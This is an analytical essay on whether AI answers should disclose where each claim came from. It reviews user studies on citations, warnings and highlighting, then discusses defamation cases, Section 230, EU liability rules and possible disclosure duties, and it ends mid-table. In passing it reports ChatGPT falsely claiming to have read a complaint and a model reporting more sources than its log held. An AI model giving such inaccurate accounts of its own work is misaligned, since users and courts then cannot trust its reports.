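Some readers assume that an AI answer came from the source it cites. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. One said a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Such a reader already treats an ordinary link as a source disclosure, even though the answer sometimes didn't come from the linked page.

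### Do users prefer answers with more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to their own question without knowing which model had written which. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, software checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and models that cite more may also write better answers.

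Researchers voting on answers to scientific questions, by contrast, preferred fewer citations, spread over more sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of their comparisons and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. These voters knew the field and had access to the cited sources, which may explain the difference, although the questions also differed.

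Developers use votes like these to train models. If most voters reward irrelevant links, a provider has little commercial reason to remove them.

### Links can also help people reject wrong answers

Greater trust is harmful only if it makes people believe more false answers, so measuring whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones is more useful than measuring trust alone. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people submitted Theta's answer when it gave no explanation.

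| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 67% | 78% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. These effects were smaller when Theta also explained its answers. Forty-five participants said they had overruled Theta when it disagreed with the linked pages, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking links.

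People still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with links, and they were more confident after those answers (5.43 on a 7-point scale) than after wrong answers without links (4.92). The links were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues expect that junk or broken links would not help and might do harm. The benefit of links therefore depends on whether the linked pages are relevant and accurate, which readers can't know without opening them.

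Showing people the retrieved text may also help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who saw it judged correctly 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw retrieved passages instead and 49% for people with no help. With only 16 people per condition, the small advantage of passages over no help could be due to chance, but the harm from a convincing wrong explanation is clearer.

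### How often do readers open the links?

In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. More careful people may open more links, which could explain some of this gap.

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked citations in only 10% of the answers that had them. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. People who found a random link this way did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

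People open links even less often in ordinary use. A Pew Research Center study, described in The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI Overview appeared, people clicked a source link inside it about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same 8% and 15% but cautions that the data can't show whether overviews caused the difference, because the searches that trigger them differ from those that don't.

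*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Together, the two Pew findings suggest that most readers see the links but don't open them. Links may still protect these readers, because others who check the sources can report errors.

### General warnings

People don't seem to value a notice that only tells them AI makes mistakes. In a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly, largely because they already knew this. They preferred specific advice, such as "double-check for accuracy". New York's proposed notice that output may be inaccurate is closer to the wording they disliked. But a survey about wording doesn't show what people do when they see a warning.

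In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and count the beans or chickpeas in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the information below every piece of advice. Another saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. The table covers logic questions on which the participant and the AI at first disagreed.

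| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. It raised the ratio of good to bad advice they followed from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement. But it did not clearly improve this ratio on the jar questions, and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly on either task. Each person also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears beside every answer.

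The evidence is stronger for warnings about particular false items. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), labels on false information reduced trust in it whether they came from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI, but not every label made people less willing to share it. Unlike these labels, a "from memory" label would show only where a claim came from, not whether it was false.

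### Marking uncertain sentences

The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested made people more cautious about all advice, good and bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced the following of bad advice by 18 percentage points and of good advice by 14. If the two kinds of error are equally costly and x is the share of advice that is good, highlighting does more harm than good when

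14x > 18(1 − x),

which means when more than about 56% of the advice is good. The 14-point fall could be chance, so the threshold is rough. But an assistant that is right nine times out of ten would be well above it. Lower trust in such an assistant isn't a benefit unless it falls mainly on the wrong answers.

Li and Aral tested something closer to a source label. They highlighted some statements in green and told readers this meant "Google Search found content that's likely similar to the statement". Orange meant the search had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colors and others only orange.

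On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colors. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but if participants saw them about equally often, these averages imply that the two-color version made almost no difference. Readers also spent about five seconds less on each answer with highlighting, whereas links added about six seconds. Readers may have relied on the colors instead of reading carefully.

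The fall in trust may have been justified, because the researchers used orange for claims that had conflicting evidence online. But participants rated only the whole answer, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted only the orange claims or every claim.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that splits an AI answer into claims and links each one to evidence in the source documents. People appreciated the detail but found the screen cluttered. They trusted the AI less after using the tool than after using ordinary citations, but they relied on the answers just as much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for confidence scores, which made people's trust better match the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

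### The implied truth effect

When some items carry a warning, people may assume someone has checked the rest. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which unlabeled items gained credibility even after the researchers had explained the labeling policy.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), researchers labeled AI-generated images but not human-made ones. The labels made participants more likely to believe misleading claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labeled AI images. According to the paper, Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labeled AI-generated headlines.

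The image experiment is a useful comparison for source disclosure because the labels "AI-generated" and "from memory" both describe how something was produced rather than whether it is true. Some participants may still have read the "AI-generated" label as a sign of misinformation.

If the assistant marked the sentences in the Tarnwick answer that came from memory, it would mark the true sentences about the founding date and the Navy pumps. It would not mark the revenue figure or the false explanation for the Hull closure. If readers reacted as they did to the images, they would doubt the two true sentences and believe the false one more, even though every mark was accurate.

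A simple calculation shows when such marks would reduce belief in falsehoods. Let m be the share of false sentences that carry a mark. Let d be how much a mark lowers belief in a false sentence, and u how much the missing mark raises belief in the others. Average belief in false sentences falls only if

md > (1 − m)u.

d would have to be more than four times u if a fifth of the false sentences came from memory, but only more than a quarter of u if four-fifths did. The marks would therefore work best in a product whose errors come mostly from memory, such as an assistant that rarely searches. In the Tarnwick answer, m is 0, so marks could only increase belief in the falsehood.

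Marking every sentence would leave none unmarked, but "from a retrieved page" might itself sound like an endorsement of the Hull sentence.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this effect occurs between sentences of the same AI answer. Li and Aral's orange-only version marked some sentences and not others, as such a test requires, but it did not collect a separate rating for each sentence.

### An experiment on "from memory" labels

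No published experiment appears to have tested a label telling readers whether a claim came from retrieved sources or model memory. Some people in the Theta experiment treated missing links as a reason for doubt, so a "no source found" label might have a similar effect. But highlighting and PaperTrail both made people more cautious without clearly improving their decisions.

An experiment could settle much of this. Participants would read AI answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, and every answer would include links. To be sure of each sentence's origin, the researchers could use facts that the model can get only from the page or only from memory, as Brink and colleagues did. The answers should contain about as many errors as real ones, because a warning that helps when half the advice is wrong may do harm when a tenth is. The researchers would randomly assign participants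 to one of five versions:

- links only
- links and a general reminder to verify
- links and a "from memory" mark on remembered sentences
- links and a mark on every sentence, either "from memory" or "from a retrieved page"
- links and a mark on every sentence showing whether the linked page confirms it

Some participants should see accurate marks and others should see marks with the error rates of current detectors.

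The main measure would be participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely each sentence is to be true. Subtracting their average rating of false sentences from their average rating of true ones would show how well they tell the two apart. The researchers should also record which links participants open, whether they make better decisions when money is at stake, and what they think the marks mean. Repeating the test after several weeks of use would show whether participants had begun to ignore the marks.

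The case for requiring origin labels would be strong if they helped readers tell true sentences from false ones better than the general reminder did, without raising belief in unmarked falsehoods. The improvement would also have to persist despite realistic labeling errors and after weeks of use. Evidence that the labels lowered belief in true and false sentences equally, or made unmarked falsehoods more convincing, would count against a mandate. If marks showing whether the page confirms a sentence worked better, lawmakers would have little reason to require origin labels for ordinary readers.

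The experiment would need thousands of participants, since Li and Aral had about 800 per group and could barely detect the effect of links. Ideally it would also run in a real product. Li and Aral doubted that search companies would publish such tests, but a news publisher has allowed one. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes a trial in which The Washington Post randomly showed 37,561 readers either ordinary search results or the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. A similar trial could compare answers with and without origin labels and use a short survey to measure what readers believed.

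## What would a source disclosure prove in court?

Suppose a customer reads in an AI assistant's answer that safety inspectors found Tarnwick's Hull plant dangerous. The customer cancels an order, and Tarnwick sues the assistant's provider for defamation. The customer may have seen a label beside the sentence, such as "from a retrieved page". The provider may also have records of what the system did, which the customer never saw. The label and the records would serve quite different purposes in the case.

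A label matters mainly because it can make the customer more or less likely to believe the sentence. It is only as reliable as evidence of the sentence's origin as the process that produced it. Software can generate a reliable "web search used" label from the search log, but a label written by the model is just more generated text, like ChatGPT's false claim to have read the complaint about Walters.

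Starbuck relies on this kind of text when he quotes Google's AI as admitting a bias against him. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Volokh calls such quotations red herrings. He doubts that an AI's statements count as admissions by its maker, or even as evidence of the facts.

### What the provider's records would show

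| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the system searched, when, and for what | Whether it used the results |
| Saved copies of fetched pages | What each page contained at that moment | Whether the text reached the model |
| The model's complete input | Which passages, instructions and earlier messages the model had | Which of them shaped a given sentence |
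| Model version and settings | Which system an expert should rerun | Whether a rerun repeats what happened the first time |
| The answer as displayed | What the user could see, including labels and links | Whether the user read or believed it |

For the Hull sentence, these records would show that the model received both pages as input and that neither connects the inspection with the closure. That is strong evidence that the system made the connection. A list of web addresses would be weaker evidence, because the newspaper may have since edited its report.

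The records are better evidence that a detail didn't come from a page than that it did. If the complete input contains nothing about Navy pumps, that detail came from the model's parameters, whether the model remembered it or made it up. But the founding date appears in the announcement, so the records would make the announcement look like the source even though the date came from memory.

An expert could run the editing test on the saved page if the old model version still exists. Most systems choose words partly at random, so one rerun would prove little. When Riehl and Walters entered the original prompts a day later, ChatGPT didn't repeat the accusation. The expert would have to run the question many times and report how often the date changed. That rate would be evidence of what the system tends to do rather than of what it did for this customer.

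Providers currently decide which records to keep. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson advise companies to keep logs of "prompts, outputs, and moderation actions". That list leaves out the fetched pages and the rest of the model's input. A provider that kept only those logs could prove what the assistant wrote about Hull, but not which pages the assistant had retrieved.

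American courts can order a party to hand over records it has, and Funk and Anderson report that one federal court has made an AI company preserve user logs. If a company deletes records to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company. Neither rule requires a company to create records.

### Publication and falsity

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that an answer to a single user may meet the requirement that someone else received the statement, if the law treats the company behind the AI as the speaker. The provider's records could prove that the answer reached someone. Starbuck, the plaintiff in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), doesn't have such records yet. According to the court, his lawyer acknowledged that two people who had approached him about the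 accusations would eventually have to be named and questioned, and called this "probably our problem".

Whether the Hull sentence is false depends on why the plant closed. The lease and the inspectors' findings would settle that, wherever the model got the claim. The Munich judges assessed falsity without examining the model, by comparing the overview with its links and considering the parties' evidence about the publishers' business. Funk and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg Government, argue that proving an output false and harmful requires "technical transparency into how the model generated the statement", which is too strong for falsity. Quinn Emanuel also notes that in most AI defamation cases nobody disputes that the statement is false.

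### Fault

Technical records matter more when a plaintiff has to prove fault. If an American court treated Tarnwick as a private figure, the company would usually have to show that the provider was negligent. One false sentence doesn't prove carelessness, but records of many answers could show how often the system joins unrelated facts and whether a check the provider could have afforded would have caught the error. Walters lost partly because he had no such evidence.

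In a real case similar to the Hull sentence, Microsoft's Bing described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and then used "however" to introduce the prison term of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. If Bing's AI had retrieved pages about both men, a record of its input would have shown that it merged two people whose names were spelled differently. Quinn Emanuel reports that the court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so there may never be a public ruling.

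A public figure has to prove actual malice, and retrieval logs help much less with that. Judge Adams explained that the people responsible for the publication must themselves have known the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true. A list of fetched pages doesn't show what any employee knew. Complaint records might, because they show who received a warning, when, and what they did about it. The Volokh Conspiracy says Google could be found to have acted with actual malice if, as alleged, its staff and lawyers knew of the false statements and it then failed to act. Courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint is evidence of knowledge only for answers that come after it.

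Once a provider receives a complaint about a false answer, knowing where the falsehood came from helps it choose a fix. It can stop retrieving a page that contains a falsehood, but if the falsehood is in the model's memory, it may have to filter the answers or change the model. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority requiring a complaint to include that explanation, but the question may come up again at trial, and records of the falsehood's origin would help to answer it.

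Source labels could also create evidence against the provider. Suppose its software marked a damaging sentence "no source found" and displayed it anyway. A plaintiff would argue that the provider had reason to doubt the sentence. The provider would reply that an automatic flag doesn't show that any employee doubted it. That reply is stronger against a claim of actual malice than against a claim of negligence, where the plaintiff can ask why the system didn't withhold the sentence. A provider worried about this might prefer not to run the check unless the law required it.

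### Causation and damage

To prove causation in a defamation case, the plaintiff must show that the answer led to the loss, not that a page led to the answer. The provider's records could confirm that Tarnwick's customer received the Hull sentence before canceling, which is worth proving because different users can get different answers to the same question. The records can't show why the customer canceled, so Tarnwick would also need the customer's testimony or emails.

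Wolf River Electric has to connect its lost contracts to Google's AI overviews. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. Quinn Emanuel reports that the company alleges documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. Google's records might link particular customers to particular overviews, but they would do little to justify the much larger damages claim.

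A label could help either the customer or the provider on this part of the case. A label reading "from a retrieved page", next to a link to Tarnwick's own announcement, would give the customer a good reason to believe the sentence. If the label read "no source found", the provider would argue that the customer canceled for some other reason or should have checked first.

### "We only passed it on"

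Providers would have a legal reason to prefer the label "retrieved". Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Google is therefore immune when it shows an extract from someone else's defamatory page. But anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as its content provider.

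Volokh argues in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that this immunity doesn't extend to accusations that an AI program composes. Human writers, like models, learn their words from other people's texts, and they are still responsible for what they assemble from them. Like the Munich judges, he adds that the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue.

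Jess Miers, by contrast, argued in a 2023 article that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. One argument for this protection is that a model only remixes what other people wrote. The Daily Journal responds that this argument should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood didn't exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. That is hard to prove when the claim came from the model's memory, since few outsiders can search the training data, but if the claim was retrieved, the court can compare the answer with the saved pages.

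Volokh concedes in a footnote that an AI program's maker may still be immune if the program accurately restates or summarizes existing material, a view he takes from the law professor Derek Bambauer. Suppose the local newspaper had reported that inspectors closed the Hull plant because it was dangerous, and the assistant had repeated this correctly. In the United States, the saved page would be the provider's best evidence, and Tarnwick might have to sue the newspaper instead. In the actual example, the saved pages help Tarnwick because neither contains the accusation. The label "retrieved" would be accurate in both cases, so a court that relied on it without reading the pages could decide the actual example wrongly.

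Courts have not settled the question yet. Google based its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit on damages, publication and actual malice, and assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes Goldberg as agreeing that AI companies are "substantially more vulnerable" to defamation claims than traditional platforms.

*Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 case about scam advertising, supports the same conclusion. Meta's AI can generate versions of an advertisement, and the court found it plausible that text or images chosen entirely by the algorithm were Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call this finding unprecedented, but say the court could have denied immunity on another ground.

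A provider that loses an early argument about Section 230 may also have to hand over records before a higher court reviews the decision. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a ruling that denied it immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that companies will have to fight long and costly suits before they can appeal. The same delay could give someone suing an AI company access to its logs.

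The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar exemption for hosting services, which store information that users provide. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. An AI answer fits this definition poorly because the user provides only the prompt and the system generates the rest (Verfassungsblog, 2026). An LSE blog post considers the opposite reading, that users in a sense "provide" the answer because their questions prompt it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, and that search engines and online platforms are both hosting services.

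According to Pinsent Masons, the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must meet the resulting duties by January 2027. The Next Web reports that the designation covers only ChatGPT's retrieval features, and argues that calling it a platform would have implied that its output is other people's content. OpenAI might use a "retrieved" label to argue that a sentence belongs to the search engine, but the model still wrote the sentence. The Munich judges refused Google the protections for hosts and search engines for that reason. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon consider AI output in an appeal from Hamm, although that case concerns unfair competition.

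Even if a hosting argument succeeded, the exemption would be of little use for answers that keep appearing after a clear complaint. Loschelder (2026) adds that, according to a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, a platform can be responsible under data protection law for personal data in users' posts even if it doesn't know what the posts contain.

The incentive is partly good, because a provider that wants to look like a conduit has a reason to keep its answers close to the retrieved text, which makes them easier to check. But the provider might also label sentences as retrieved when the model has changed them.

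### "We warned the reader"

A "from memory" label could also help a provider by serving as a warning. One argument available to AI companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, is that everyone knows people should verify AI output, so no reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. Disclaimers strengthen that argument. The label also comes close to what Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, advises AI companies to do, which is to warn users when an answer may be unreliable, "particularly when the model lacks access to the information requested".

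Volokh, however, doesn't think a warning of possible error rules out liability, and he points to his earlier argument on this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. American law has long treated gossip much as Walters argued, because listeners may believe a rumor or act on the risk that it is true. A customer who only suspects that the Hull plant was dangerous may still order valves from the other supplier.

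In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he says that perhaps the strongest argument for giving AI companies immunity is that their output is a valuable first attempt at research, which users can then check. A "from memory" label would support this argument by marking a claim as something still to be verified. The argument is reasonable for a journalist like Riehl, who had the real complaint to check against. It is much weaker for ordinary readers, who rarely open links and would have none to open for a claim made from memory.

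The label's wording would also matter. If a provider told a court that "from memory" meant "don't believe this," it would be relying on a warning that the label didn't state. The defense would weaken further if the provider's detector mislabeled many claims, as existing detectors do. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by stating that a source label is no defense to defamation, much as the European Commission's guidelines treat marks on AI content.

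### When the label itself is wrong

A wrong label adds a second falsehood to the answer. If the assistant marked the Hull sentence "from Tarnwick's announcement", the customer would think the company itself had admitted the plant was dangerous. That would make the accusation more damaging and harder to excuse with a general warning.

A publisher falsely named as a source may also have a legal claim. The Indian news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in Delhi, alleging that ChatGPT attributed invented material to it, including an interview that never took place. According to Quinn Emanuel, The New York Times and other American publishers have brought trademark claims over false attributions. These claims depend on whether the publisher printed the material, which anyone with access to its archive can check.

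Laws against deceptive business practices address a different problem: a company's misleading claims about its labels in general. The Texas attorney general's case against Pieces Technologies is a useful precedent. Pieces, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' records and drafted clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

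Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Such a rate takes a great deal of evidence to establish. If testers check n outputs and find no severe errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, they would need

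n = 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 checked outputs without one severe error.

The settlement, announced on September 18, 2024 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024), required no payment. According to the Texas Attorney General, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The case shows what a regulator can obtain under an ordinary consumer law, but no court decided whether the advertising was unlawful.

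A regulator could use the same approach against a provider that advertised its source labels as 99% accurate without adequate tests. Even a true figure might mislead. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a provider that marked every claim "from a page" could advertise nearly 92% accuracy, although its labels identified none of the remembered claims. An honest advertisement would also have to give the share of remembered claims that the labels correctly identify.

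Deceptive-practice law would be less useful to Tarnwick, because it mainly protects people who use or buy a product, and a regulator is unlikely to pursue one mislabeled sentence. Tarnwick could still use the wrong label as evidence in its defamation case.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people stronger rights to evidence than most European countries have offered. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but an existing AI system can come under the new ones if it is substantially modified, including by a software update.

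Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had published drafts, and twelve had not. People in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

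Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the patient is injured. Under Article 9 of the EU directive, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under the directive's preamble, this evidence can include new documents that the provider must compile from evidence it already has. A provider might therefore have to turn raw logs into a readable account of which pages the model received. If those pages gave the correct dose, the records would be strong evidence that the system had failed.

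If the provider doesn't comply with the order, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works. The provider can rebut each presumption.

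These rules cover only evidence that the provider has, so a provider that never saved the retrieved pages couldn't produce them. But according to the preamble, courts should also presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. The law doesn't currently require general chatbots to log the pages they retrieve. If lawmakers made this logging a safety requirement, a missing log could help the patient's case almost as much as a log containing evidence against the provider.

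Warnings count for less under the directive than they did in *Walters*, because the preamble makes clear that they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The patient would also face an obstacle: the directive treats software as a product, but not information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a newspaper's incorrect advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a wrong dose is likewise just bad information. The patient could answer that the software generated the dose by running, and that the preamble describes software as causing damage in this way. No court has yet decided between these arguments.

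The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation. It covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only people can claim, not companies, and purely financial loss isn't enough. Someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, might qualify if the accusation caused a medically recognized psychological injury, but he would still have to overcome the argument about information. Tarnwick couldn't use the directive at all and would need to rely on national defamation law, along with whatever access to the provider's records that law allows.

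## Which disclosure duties could be met and checked?

A disclosure duty works only if providers can comply with it and an inspector can catch those who don't. Lawmakers could require a notice of whether a search ran, a supporting citation for each claim, a label giving each claim's origin, stored records, or independently audited error rates. They could also require no disclosure and leave providers to face lawsuits over their systems' answers.

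### Notices that a search ran

One rule would require providers to show with every answer whether the system had looked anything up. OpenAI already gives developers a log entry for each search, and a few lines of code could turn that entry into a notice. The notice should be based on the log rather than the model's own report. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a small test by the developer rhyannonjoy, found that the model often reported more sources than the log contained.

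The law would have to define "search" broadly. In *Farris*, a staff member uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, so the tool had material to use even if it never ran a search. A useful notice would cover everything the system opened, including databases and the user's own files.

An inspector with access to the logs could compare them with the notices. An inspector without access could publish a page containing an invented fact, such as the opening date of a nonexistent museum, wait for search engines to index it, and then ask the assistant about the museum. If the assistant gives the invented date under a notice reading "no search", the notice is false.

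A provider could make the notice meaningless by running a quick search for every question, even when the model doesn't need one. Some products do this without intending to mislead. For example, one of OpenAI's interfaces always searches before answering, so its notice would never change. The notice itself would cost almost nothing, but needless searches would slow answers down, and OpenAI charges developers for each search.

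### Citations that support each claim

A duty to cite a source for each factual claim would require the provider to find a page for the claim, check that the page supports it, and remove or mark any claim without support. The technology to display such citations exists, since OpenAI and xAI both supply the address of each cited page and the exact stretch of the answer it belongs to. OpenAI also requires developers to make citations "clearly visible and clickable", a private rule that covers only the display part of this duty.

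Checking the cited page is harder. OpenAI's documentation describes the marked text as the place where a source was "used", but a citation's position can't establish that the text came from that source. Some sources also have no page to open. OpenAI's sports, weather and finance data come from live feeds, which appear in the source list under a label, so an inspector would need a saved copy of the data.

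Inspectors would check a sample of answers by reading the cited pages, as researchers already do. A provider could raise its score by writing vaguer claims, which more pages support, or by copying sentences from its sources. It could also cite unreliable pages, including pages another AI wrote. Inspectors would catch none of this unless the rule also set standards for sources, and someone would then have to decide which websites count as reliable.

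This rule would take more work to meet and check than most. The system would have to search for facts that the model already gets right, and a checker would have to read the cited passages again. Because those passages are usually much longer than the answer, checking an answer could take more computing than writing it.

### Labels giving each claim's origin

A provider would have to determine whether each claim came from a retrieved source or from memory. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested can score every number in an answer by running the model once more without the retrieved pages, so computing power is not the main obstacle. A provider can use this detector because it has the word probabilities the detector needs.

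But the labels would often be wrong, and penalties could make them worse. For all six models in that study, a provider would do at least as well by marking every claim "from a source" as by following the detector. A law that punished all wrong labels equally would therefore reward providers for giving every claim the same label.

In the most favorable case that Abbas and colleagues report, a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, and flagging 35% of claims from Qwen2.5-14B reduces the weighted total of errors by 46%. That result might justify a voluntary warning in some products, but it is a weak basis for fining a provider over a wrong label.

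An outside inspector could check some labels by editing pages. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to websites they choose, so an inspector could publish a page on a test site, change a date on it, and see whether the answer changes. This might be hard in practice, because rhyannonjoy found that the restriction didn't work. Even a successful test couldn't show that a label was wrong when the page and the model's memory agree.

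### Stored records

This rule would require providers to keep the model's complete input, copies of the retrieved pages, the model version and the answer, and to produce them for a court or regulator. Current developer tools supply part of this record. OpenAI can list every web address the model consulted, but its log doesn't always include the search query. A separate setting controls how much text from the results reaches the model, so the list of addresses doesn't show which passages the model received.

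Inspectors could test the records by asking the product questions, saving the answers, and later requesting the matching records. A missing page or an altered passage would show that the records were unreliable. The provider could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the records' content.

A provider could most easily evade the rule by keeping an incomplete record, such as page addresses without the text. It could also buy its search results from another company and claim not to hold the pages. The law would therefore have to specify what the record must contain and make the provider responsible for its suppliers.

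Storage is cheap. Suppose each record contains 100 kilobytes of text, about 16,000 words, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A million records would take up 100 gigabytes, and keeping them for a year would cost

100 × $0.02 × 12 = $24.

Protecting the records from hackers and answering requests for them would cost far more.

### Audited error rates

Under an audit rule, independent checkers would test each product regularly and publish how often its answers contained false or unsupported claims. Providers would have to give the checkers access and not block their software.

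The time an audit takes depends on how rare the errors are. Annotators in a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues took about four minutes per answer to check citations. At that pace, checking 1,000 answers would take about 67 hours, and if a fifth of them contained an unsupported claim, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. To establish that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contained a serious falsehood about a person, auditors would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding one. That would take about 2,000 hours, or longer if they had to investigate each accusation.

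A provider could recognize the auditors' questions and use more computing power to answer them, or it could give the auditors a better version of the product. OpenAI lets developers choose how long a model reasons and how much search text it receives, so the same model can produce more or less thorough answers. Auditors would need unpublished questions and ordinary accounts, and they would have to repeat the test after major updates. They should not depend on the provider for their fees.

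### Liability without a disclosure duty

Without a disclosure duty, a provider wouldn't have to do anything in advance, and courts would examine an answer only after someone sued. That can be enough, as when the Munich publishers obtained their injunction without seeing Google's logs. According to PPC Land, the judges noted that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had reviewed the statements. Google also argued that an update had removed the false text, but the judges found that its algorithms might produce the text again.

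A company facing such rulings has a reason to check answers and keep evidence of its checks. It may also have a reason to keep fewer records, settle quietly or send disputes to private arbitration. Some providers might refuse to answer questions about named people, which would prevent defamation but also block useful information.

Much of the burden would fall on the people harmed, who would have to discover the answer, hire a lawyer and prove their case. Many harmful errors would never reach a court. A wrong statement about tax rules does not defame anyone, and the victim of a false accusation in a private chat may never learn of it.

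### The six rules in four cases

The table shows what each rule would have added in the cases described earlier, assuming the provider complied.

| Rule | *Walters* | Munich overview | *Mata* | *Farris* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
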